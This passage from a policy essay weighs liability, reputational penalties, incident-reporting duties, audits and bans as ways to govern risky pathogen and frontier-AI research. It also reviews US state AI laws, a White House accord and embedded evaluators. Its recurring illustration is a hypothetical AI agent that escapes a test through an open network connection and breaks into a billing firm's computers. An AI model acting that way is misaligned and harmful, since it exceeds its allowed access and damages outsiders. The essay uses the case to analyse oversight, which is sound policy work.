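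A company can generally avoid liability under the directive if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers cannot yet predict many of their models' failures. But they would have to show that nobody could have discovered the problem, and a test published by another laboratory might be enough to defeat the defence.

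The directive would do little for the victims of the escaped agent. The billing firm could not claim, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes records used purely for business. The injured patient could bring a claim, but the company would reply that it had never put the model on the market or into service.

The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped both of them. It covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses, and would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims of tests must therefore rely mainly on each country's ordinary negligence law, which leaves the EU's reform weakest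 for research.

### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Some legislators want to protect developers who follow safety or disclosure rules from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to advise clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents on how its model works and where it fails, and keep them up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. California's SB 813, introduced the same year, originally offered developers certified by state-supervised private bodies a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

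The case for such shields is much the same as Schwartzstein and Shleifer's case for setting standards in advance. A developer that cannot predict a jury's verdict may delay a useful model or take precautions that would help its defense in court but don't make anyone safer. Certification could also protect a company that tried an unfamiliar way to control its agents.

A complete shield from liability works like a negligence rule in which a certifier, rather than a court, decides how much care is required. That makes liability predictable but removes the incentive to exceed the standard. Suppose a certified developer discovers a safety test that costs $1m and would prevent $5m of expected harm. The developer would save money by running the test under strict liability but lose $1m by running it under a shield, unless the certifier already required it. AI standards are likely to lag behind the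 models, so they would often omit worthwhile tests like this one.

Certifiers may also be lenient if developers choose and pay them. A liability shield that ends cases early would keep out of court the kind of internal documents that revealed what DuPont knew about PFOA. FDA review makes the shields for medical devices and vaccines defensible, but a developer that merely publishes a description of its model has passed no comparable review.

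A better compromise would be to presume that a developer who complied with the standard took reasonable care, unless a claimant shows that the developer knew of a danger the standard missed. This would protect honest developers from much of the uncertainty while leaving them a reason to act on what they discover. But it could discourage them from looking for new dangers, so the presumption should depend on regular testing by outsiders.

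## Reputation as a restraint

A reputational penalty is what an actor loses, apart from any fine or damages, because others will no longer deal with it on the same terms. After an accident, funders may reject a scientist's next application, journals may question her papers more closely, and colleagues may stop citing or working with her. A company may lose customers and recruits, have to offer investors better terms, or face a regulator that no longer trusts its statements.

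Harm leads to a reputational penalty only if people see it, trace it to the actor responsible and care enough to treat that actor differently. If nobody traced an outbreak to the influenza laboratory, the laboratory's reputation would not suffer. The billing firm could tell the newspapers about the break-in, but any loss to the AI company would then depend on its customers, who were not harmed themselves. They might leave if they feared that the same agent would damage their own systems, but sympathy for the billing firm would give them much less reason to go.

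### Share prices after pollution

Polluters mostly harm people who do not buy from them, so the fall in a polluter's share price after a violation can show whether investors expect customers to leave over harm to strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how much market value a company lost on news of a violation and compared the loss with the fines, damages and cleanup costs it paid. If a company loses $100m of market value and pays $80m in these costs, the other $20m is an estimate of the business that investors expect it to lose.

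*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with data on penalties for 148 of them. The first report of an allegation cut a company's share value by an average of 1.69 per cent, after adjusting for market movements. When cases that first reached the press at settlement were excluded, reputational damage accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of harm and the cost of cleaning it up made no difference.

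Fraud produces the opposite pattern. Mirova reports that the same economists had earlier traced more than 90 per cent of companies' losses after fraud to damaged reputation. Fraud harms people the company trades with, and they can stop doing business with it.

In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated an earlier study with more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty. Average legal penalties had risen, but they had fallen relative to the companies' value. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* examined 73 events at power and oil companies between 1970 and 1992 and found no significant market response overall. It concludes that markets punish companies only for harming their customers or suppliers.

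There are exceptions. Customers seem to have reacted to BP's 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers, because the company's margins and sales volumes fell significantly in the following weeks. Social media may also have made investors more sensitive. Mirova summarises a study of 114 million tweets about large American companies from 2016 to 2022, which found that a burst of criticism cut returns by 0.29 per cent on the day. The effect came mostly from criticism about social issues and how companies were run.

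Polluters may still lose some business even though the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But if the true figure is around a fifth of a small loss, avoiding it would rarely justify an expensive precaution. A laboratory whose potential victims are strangers should expect a similarly small loss, unless its funders care more about strangers than a polluter's customers do.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

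Publicity had a much larger effect on workplace safety. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule for press releases. Its regional offices would send local newspapers and trade publications the details of any inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity on other employers. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so any later difference between the neighbours of the two groups probably comes from the publicity.

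After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and fewer workers were injured. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

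Employers appear to have feared pressure from their own workers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, where staff could use bad publicity to demand changes. Some business customers also reacted, including Starbucks, which dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Managers may also have read the press releases as a sign that inspectors were coming. In a draft of the study, Johnson (2017) acknowledges that publicity could change what managers believe about enforcement. The difference between areas with strong and weak unions suggests that this is not the whole explanation. But the expectation of inspections could also produce that difference, because workers can request inspections and well-organised workers may do so more often.

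The results fit those on pollution. Workers are the people in danger, and an employer has to keep dealing with them. Laboratory technicians are in a similar position, since an escaped virus would usually infect them first. Publicity about torn gloves and needle injuries could therefore make laboratories safer by leading staff to press for precautions, some of which would also protect the passengers on the train.

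### Scientists after a retraction

Laboratory accidents with a known culprit are too rare for a study like Johnson's. Economists have instead studied retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper because of error or misconduct. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017) followed American biomedical faculty who had a paper retracted. Citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10 per cent relative to citations to similar scientists' work. Eminent scientists lost more citations than less prominent ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

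Lu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that each earlier publication lost a comparable 6.9 per cent of its citations a year. But other scientists do not always blame the right person. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that when a team has a paper retracted, its eminent members lose few citations to their earlier work, while their junior co-authors lose many. This is compatible with the finding about eminent scientists and misconduct, because that study compares scientists who each had a retraction, while this one compares members of the same team.

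Junior scientists are also more likely to leave research after a retraction. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) linked 4,578 retracted papers to 14,579 authors. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many young scientists leave research anyway, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of these authors with others who had similar careers but no retraction. Those with a retraction left earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention. About three-quarters of retracted papers received no online attention in the six months on either side of the retraction.

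A laboratory head who decides how to contain a virus may therefore lose less than a student who tears a glove. Retractions are also only loosely comparable to accidents, because colleagues learn from a retraction that a paper may be wrong. They have no such reason to stop citing a sound paper from a dangerous experiment, and controversy may bring it more readers.

### Uber, Cruise and the companies that carried on

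Self-driving cars are a closer comparison to risky research, because companies test them among people who never agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board's report (NTSB, 2019) focused on the inadequate safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit.

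Few outsiders had known enough to judge Uber before then. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Most were minor, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and an operator once had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's transport and public safety departments had collected no safety information from the companies.

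Uber stopped all its tests after Herzberg's death, including those in places where no regulator had told it to. It began an internal review and hired a former head of the NTSB as an adviser, according to KQED. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports that the company resumed testing in Pennsylvania in December 2018, with revised software and significant new restrictions.

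On 2 October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

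| | Uber after March 2018 | Cruise after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Arizona's governor suspended its testing there | California suspended its driverless permits |
| Halt that no regulator required | All testing elsewhere, for nine months | Driverless service in other states |
| Funding | Outside investors committed $1bn 13 months later | GM cut spending, then stopped funding robotaxis after 14 months |
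| What became of the work | It resumed with new safeguards, and Uber sold the unit in December 2020 | Driverless passenger service never returned |

The halts that no regulator required are the best evidence of a reputational effect, although both companies may also have feared lawsuits or another accident. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, so liability was also a factor.

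Investors kept funding Uber after the death. Toyota put $500m into the company five months later, and in April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1bn in the self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25bn (Toyota, 2019). Uber sold the unit the following year, but the pandemic had reduced its income and it was dropping expensive projects, so the sale is weak evidence of a lasting stigma.

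Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff within three months. GM's later decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis is harder to explain by reputation alone. Cruise had lost nearly $2bn in 2022, before the collision, and GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The suspension had helped that competition by leaving San Francisco's driverless taxi market to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

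Waymo kept operating both times. It opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs nine months after Herzberg died in the same metropolitan area. In August 2024, ten months after California suspended Cruise, Waymo said it was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week. Regulators and passengers could evidently tell the companies apart. But Waymo also had a richer parent company and may have had better cars, so its growth does not show how much the loss of reputation harmed Cruise.

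Reputation and the other pressures together moderated Uber's research. They halted Cruise's work, while the field as a whole kept growing.

### Penalties that stop growing with the harm

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped propose compulsory insurance for pathogen research, doubts that conscience can make scientists careful enough. As 80,000 Hours summarises his argument, a researcher whose accident killed five people would feel extremely bad, and one whose accident killed 500 million would feel worse, but not 100 million times worse.

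Reputation, like liability, deters an organisation only up to the value of what it has to lose. A company that would lose all its customers after an accident that killed a thousand people would lose no more after one that killed a million. The illustrative laboratory's $1m precaution prevents one escape every 1,250 years on average, so a university that cared only about its reputation would buy it only if an escape would cost more than $1.25bn in lost grants, students and donations. A university with $500m in assets may not have that much to lose.

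Reputation can still help if the same precaution prevents smaller accidents that people notice. Suppose the laboratory also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of a publicised exposure that infects nobody outside, and the precaution cuts this to 1 in 50. A loss of $12.5m in grants after each exposure would then justify the $1m. This works only for precautions that prevent both kinds of accident. A laboratory could protect its reputation with better gloves without fixing a rare fault in its ventilation.

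Reputational penalties can also be too large. One death stopped Uber's testing everywhere, in a year when vehicles killed almost 6,300 pedestrians in the United States. The comparison is misleading, however, because Uber had only about 40 test cars in Tempe, and a fault in a few test cars could spread to millions of cars if nobody corrects it before the company sells the technology. Some critics still questioned the attention that this death received.

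### The danger of punishing disclosure

Farquhar and colleagues' warning about penalising laboratories that report accidents applies to lost reputation as well as to fines, but scientists seem to forgive colleagues who admit their mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that authors lost citations after a retraction, but not when they had reported the error themselves. Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, says that about 22 per cent of retractions are self-reported, and that authors whose errors someone else reported lost about 10 per cent of their citations after a few years. Part of this difference may come from the kind of error, since authors who report their own mistakes are less likely to have committed fraud.

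Cruise's experience also suggests that concealment can hurt a company. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Another driver had caused the first impact, so if Cruise had given a full account on the first day, it might still have had a serious engineering problem but better relations with its regulators.

Concealing an accident harms an organisation's reputation only if someone discovers it. If admitting an accident costs a laboratory $2m in lost grants and exposure by someone else would cost it $10m, the laboratory loses less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. That chance was probably high for Cruise, whose car had filmed the collision, and low for most of Uber's earlier incidents. For accidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover, confidential reporting to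 a safety body would encourage disclosure more than an appeal to honesty would.

Publicity can also lead companies to be more open after an accident. In August 2020, more than two years after Herzberg died, Uber promised to publish more safety information about its cars. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, describes this as Uber's first major attempt to answer the board's criticism.

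### Accidents that stain a whole field

People who cannot tell careful actors from careless ones may distrust them all. In late 2017, 63 per cent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, according to the American Automobile Association. The share rose to 73 per cent in the spring of 2018, after Herzberg's death and a fatal Tesla crash. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites research by Azoulay and others which found that papers related to a retracted one lose 5 to 10 per cent of their citations, and that the field receives less new funding.

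When an accident damages the reputation of a whole field, each actor has less incentive to prevent one. If an accident costs ten laboratories $10m each in lost grants, the one that caused it bears only a tenth of the $100m loss. Sharing the damage also gives laboratories a reason to monitor one another, and some industries have acted on this. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows each company's chief executive how the others performed. It can turn to the government regulator if a company refuses to improve.

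The chemical industry's attempt was less successful. American manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other companies. The code had no outside inspections or serious penalties at the time, so a careless company could share the better reputation without improving its own practices.

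Uber's accident did not clearly lead self-driving companies to improve. Insurance Journal reports that in November 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was still worried about the safety culture of the "numerous other developers" running similar tests. The laboratories that alter dangerous viruses and the companies that train frontier models are at least few enough to watch each other. To do so effectively, they would need inspections like the nuclear operators' and a way to penalise a member that fails one.

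### Safety ratings of AI companies

Public ratings could help customers and recruits tell careful AI companies from careless ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the increase came from companies releasing new information during the assessment, covering about 17 of the 100 items on average. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, although the researchers changed some of the items and assessed a different group of companies.

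The index therefore changed what companies disclosed, at least in 2024, but it does not measure whether they tested their models more thoroughly or had fewer accidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has graded companies' safety practices since December 2024. The highest grade any company received was a C in the first edition and a C+ in July 2025. The institute revised its criteria between the two editions, so this small improvement may not reflect a change in companies' practices.

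The effect of such grades is hard to isolate because raters assess nearly all the leading companies at once, leaving no comparable ungraded group. Johnson had a comparison group because of OSHA's cutoff. His results suggest that AI ratings would matter most to people a company cannot easily replace, such as experienced AI researchers.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI responded within a week by telling former employees that it would not enforce those promises, although no court had ordered it to. This left them freer to describe unsafe practices that a rating based on published documents would miss.

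## Duties to report, certify and be audited

Companies and laboratories decide most of what outsiders learn about their safety. A duty of accountability takes away some of that choice. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, writes that an accountable actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular body, which he calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

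The forum need not punish the actor, but the actor must know that the forum or someone else could impose a penalty. For example, an audit office that finds waste usually cannot impose a penalty, but it can report to a parliament that can. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because a company that posts a safety report online has not had to answer anyone's questions.

A scheme can fail because one part is missing or works badly. Arizona let Uber test its cars without asking for safety information, so there was no working forum. Defra's inspector at Pirbright knew that live virus was probably entering the drains, but misjudged the danger. The consequence can also be missing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500m. A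 start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an accident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

### Laboratories and the agencies above them

A university that takes NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the university. It reviews experiments and receives reports of accidents, and NIH can suspend or end funding if the university breaks the rules. The weakness is that most members are colleagues of the researcher and work for the university that benefits from the grant. Since June 2025 NIH has made universities publish the committees' minutes, so outsiders can at least see which questions the members asked. NIH's rules do not bind a private company that takes no NIH money.

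The Select Agent Program is stricter and also covers private laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, accept inspections, let the FBI screen its staff and promptly report any loss, release or exposure. The government can suspend its work and fine it up to $500,000 for a violation, a limit that rises with inflation. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu but not ordinary seasonal influenza, so the laboratory in the ferret example might fall outside the programme, depending on its starting strain.

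In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacteria. The university did not tell CDC about the infection, or about three other workers who showed signs of exposure to the microbe that causes Q fever. A small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the infection and the exposures in 2007 by requesting the university's records under Texas law. CDC then suspended all the university's work with listed organisms, and in 2008 the university paid $1m, the largest penalty at the time under the programme regulating those organisms.

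The Texas penalty may have led other laboratories to report more incidents. CDC staff counted 16 reports of losses and releases in 2004, 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. CDC also explained more clearly in those years what counted as a release, so the penalty can't explain the whole increase. The laboratories recorded only 11 infections over the seven years, which suggests that most of the increase came from minor incidents of a kind they had previously not reported.

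EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, lost its federal funding partly because of a late report. A condition of its grant required it to tell NIH at once if an altered bat coronavirus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The progress report describing a relevant experiment was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth did not file it until August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, and denied breaking the condition. In 2023 the health department's inspector general also criticised NIH for failing to follow up on the missing report for almost two years.

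In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The penalty was severe for an organisation that relied largely on government grants, but it came more than five years after the report was due. A telephone call from NIH about the overdue report in October 2019 would probably have done more for safety. Exclusion from federal funding is also a weak penalty for a company that can pay for its own research.

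### Signatures, whistleblowers and personal penalties

Universities certify that the information in their federal grant applications and progress reports is true, which makes a lie easier to punish. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can bring five years in prison, and under the False Claims Act an institution that obtains federal money by deception can owe three times the government's loss.

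Duke University paid $112.5m in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used fabricated data, mostly on mouse lungs, to win and keep about 30 grants. Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst, had sued on the government's behalf and received $33.75m of the settlement. A university that lied about its containment to obtain a grant could face the same kind of claim. The attestations required under the July 2026 federal policy on high-risk biology also rely on liability for false statements made to obtain funding.

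The AI statutes are much weaker on this point. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and it caps the fine at $1m. It protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

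Suppose an engineer at the company in the billing example had noticed the open connection before the test. The new protection would cover her only if she had a qualifying job and reasonable cause to believe either that the company had violated SB 53 or that its work posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, so the open connection might be a violation if the company's plan had promised closed test networks. Otherwise she would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

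The state AI laws fine the company and do not require any executive to sign a certification. By contrast, the heads of American listed companies have had to certify their accounts since 2002, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Requiring the head of research to certify that test networks are isolated would give one named person a strong reason to ask whether anyone had checked them. The penalty should apply to false certificates rather than to accidents, since an executive who could go to prison for an honest mistake would have a strong motive to hide it.

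### The state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They also require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, unless it arranges another schedule, so they cover research before release.

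| Measure | Who is bound | Whom they answer to | Maximum main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | $1m per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Starts January 2027 |
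| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency, Attorney General and an outside auditor | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Starts January 2027; audits and frameworks from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | AI auditors that join the state schemes | State government | None for developers | Not yet in force |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | An overseer chosen by the president | None in law | Signed, voluntary |
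| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | None in law | Promised in September 2026 |

The Californian and New York laws are both weaker than their earlier versions. An early version of California's SB 53, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. According to the committee's analysis, late changes also cut the top penalty from $10m and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In New York, the maximum penalty fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed those changes in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

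A $1m fine is less than 0.001% of Anthropic's $131bn, too small on its own to be a reason to delay a model by even a day. The finding of a violation can still matter if it becomes evidence in a lawsuit or frightens investors. None of the three laws lets victims sue over a violation, although they leave existing rights to sue intact.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates the most flexible oversight body, a new office that can write rules and consider further reporting duties. The office will charge large developers for its running costs, so it need not depend on the state budget to pay for staff who can ask difficult questions. New York and Illinois require developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days in California.

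But all three states define a critical incident in almost the same words, so the corrupted billing records alone would not count in any of them. The injury to the patient whose operation the hospital cancelled might make the break-in reportable, but the company would first have to learn about her, and it has little reason to investigate. The definition should include any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt, since a company can recognise a break-in from its own logs.

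The three laws also share a flaw in their central duty. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little. A developer that promises to test every network twice takes a legal risk that it would avoid by promising only "appropriate safeguards". The developer must publish its reasons for any material change to the framework, which may embarrass it but does not prevent the change. Minimum requirements set by the state would remove this advantage of vague promises.

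### Who pays the auditor

Illinois also requires an outside audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer, which decides whether to hire it again the next year.

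Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a new audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

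Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

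The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator also punished most heavily. This fits Bovens's point that an accurate account must be backed by possible consequences.

The Illinois scheme resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it does not show that central payment would be enough without random assignment and repeated measurements. Illinois could adopt all three with new legislation. Its emergency management agency is already due to collect fees from large developers to run the law, and it could add the cost of audits to those fees, assign auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat a sample of their checks.

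AI audits will be harder to verify than chimney emissions. Two inspectors with good equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two auditors may disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a vague framework. An Illinois auditor judges whether the company kept its promises and followed the law's publication rules, not whether a model is safe. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking, and the state receives a redacted report. The first repeat checks should therefore focus on facts, such as whether the company ran a promised test and whether a supposedly closed network had an outside connection.

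There may also be few qualified auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. California is trying to organise the supply of auditors through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, which began as a liability shield, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

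BSA, a software trade association, called SB 813 premature because California has no general duty for private companies to be audited and audit methods are still developing. The concern about methods has some merit for judgements of how dangerous a model is, but less for simple checks of whether a company did what it said. The lack of an audit duty is a better argument for adding one than for having no approved auditors, because until California adds one, a developer with something to hide can decline an audit.

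### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding". The accord identifies who is accountable and perhaps to whom, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. A company that advertised its compliance and did not comply might still face a claim for deceiving the public, so the Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce parts of the accord.

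Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would examine its work from within, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This could fill the largest gap in the state laws, because an evaluator who is present during a test can ask about the open connection before the agent finds it. The federal nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at American reactors for this reason.

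The nuclear regulator employs its inspectors, moves them between sites so that they do not grow too close to the staff, and can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator working under a developer's voluntary promise has much less independence if the developer can send them home. Evaluators would need a fixed term, pay from a source the developer does not control, and the right to take a serious concern to a regulator without permission.

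### Protecting reports without excusing harm

All these schemes depend partly on people admitting mistakes, which penalties discourage. The Pirbright Institute reported its own breaches and was then prosecuted for them. Aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding and told their company, but the warning did not reach the pilots who crashed.

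The American government responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the aviation regulator learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

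NASA has received more than two million reports, but that total does not show how many crashes they prevented, because airlines were adopting better equipment and training in the same decades. The effect of legal protection on reporting is clearer. After a 2001 law gave Danish air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying did not become that much more dangerous in a year, so controllers must previously have left almost all of these incidents unreported.

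The state AI laws provide only part of this protection. They keep incident reports out of public records but do not stop an attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. Secrecy can also keep outsiders from discovering dangers. Patients and lawyers found dangerous medical devices in a public database, but California's agency will publish only anonymous totals from January 2027.

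A liability rule could fully protect reports of near misses, since nobody has been hurt and nobody loses compensation. Accidents are harder, because immunity would leave the victim to pay. Suppose the law required the AI company to report the break-in that cost the billing firm $3.4m, and that the firm had a 20 per cent chance of tracing it without help. Reporting would cost the company $3.4m in damages. Silence would cost it $0.68m on average, or $0.88m if a $1m fine were added on discovery, so the company would save money by not reporting even with the fine.

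Courts could reverse this by multiplying the damages for concealed harm. If damages were five times the loss, a company that hid the break-in would have a 20 per cent chance of paying $17m, an expected cost of $3.4m. That equals the cost of reporting, so any larger multiple would make reporting cheaper than concealment. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general principle in 1994. If someone who confesses pays what he would have expected to pay by staying silent, confession becomes attractive without weakening his reason to take care. Here that payment would also equal the harm, so the company would have the right incentive to check its network in the first place.

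The law could also keep the report out of court while letting the victim obtain the underlying logs. A 2005 federal law already gives American hospitals similar protection for reports they send to specialised safety organisations. The AI company would still pay for the harm it caused, but its engineers could write frankly about why the accident happened. Weil's punitive damages would discourage such reports, because they make a small accident expensive to admit when it reveals a large danger. A legislature that adopted them would have to reduce the punitive part for companies that reported promptly, and accept somewhat weaker deterrence in return for earlier warnings.

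## Bans, moratoria and funding pauses

Liability, reputation and reporting duties let researchers go ahead with an experiment if they are willing to face the consequences. A prohibition takes that decision away from some researchers, and the kind of prohibition determines which ones and for how long.

| Kind | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban | A legislature | Everyone in the country, whoever pays for the work | The legislature repeals it |
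| Funding ban | A government or its funding agency | People who want that government's money | Officials withdraw it |
| Voluntary moratorium | The researchers themselves | Those who agree to it | The same researchers decide to resume |
| Injunction | A court, at someone's request | The defendants in that case | The court lifts it or a higher court overturns it |

A funding pause is a funding ban that officials intend to lift. Employers can also impose a moratorium on their own staff's research, as French research bodies did with work on prions.

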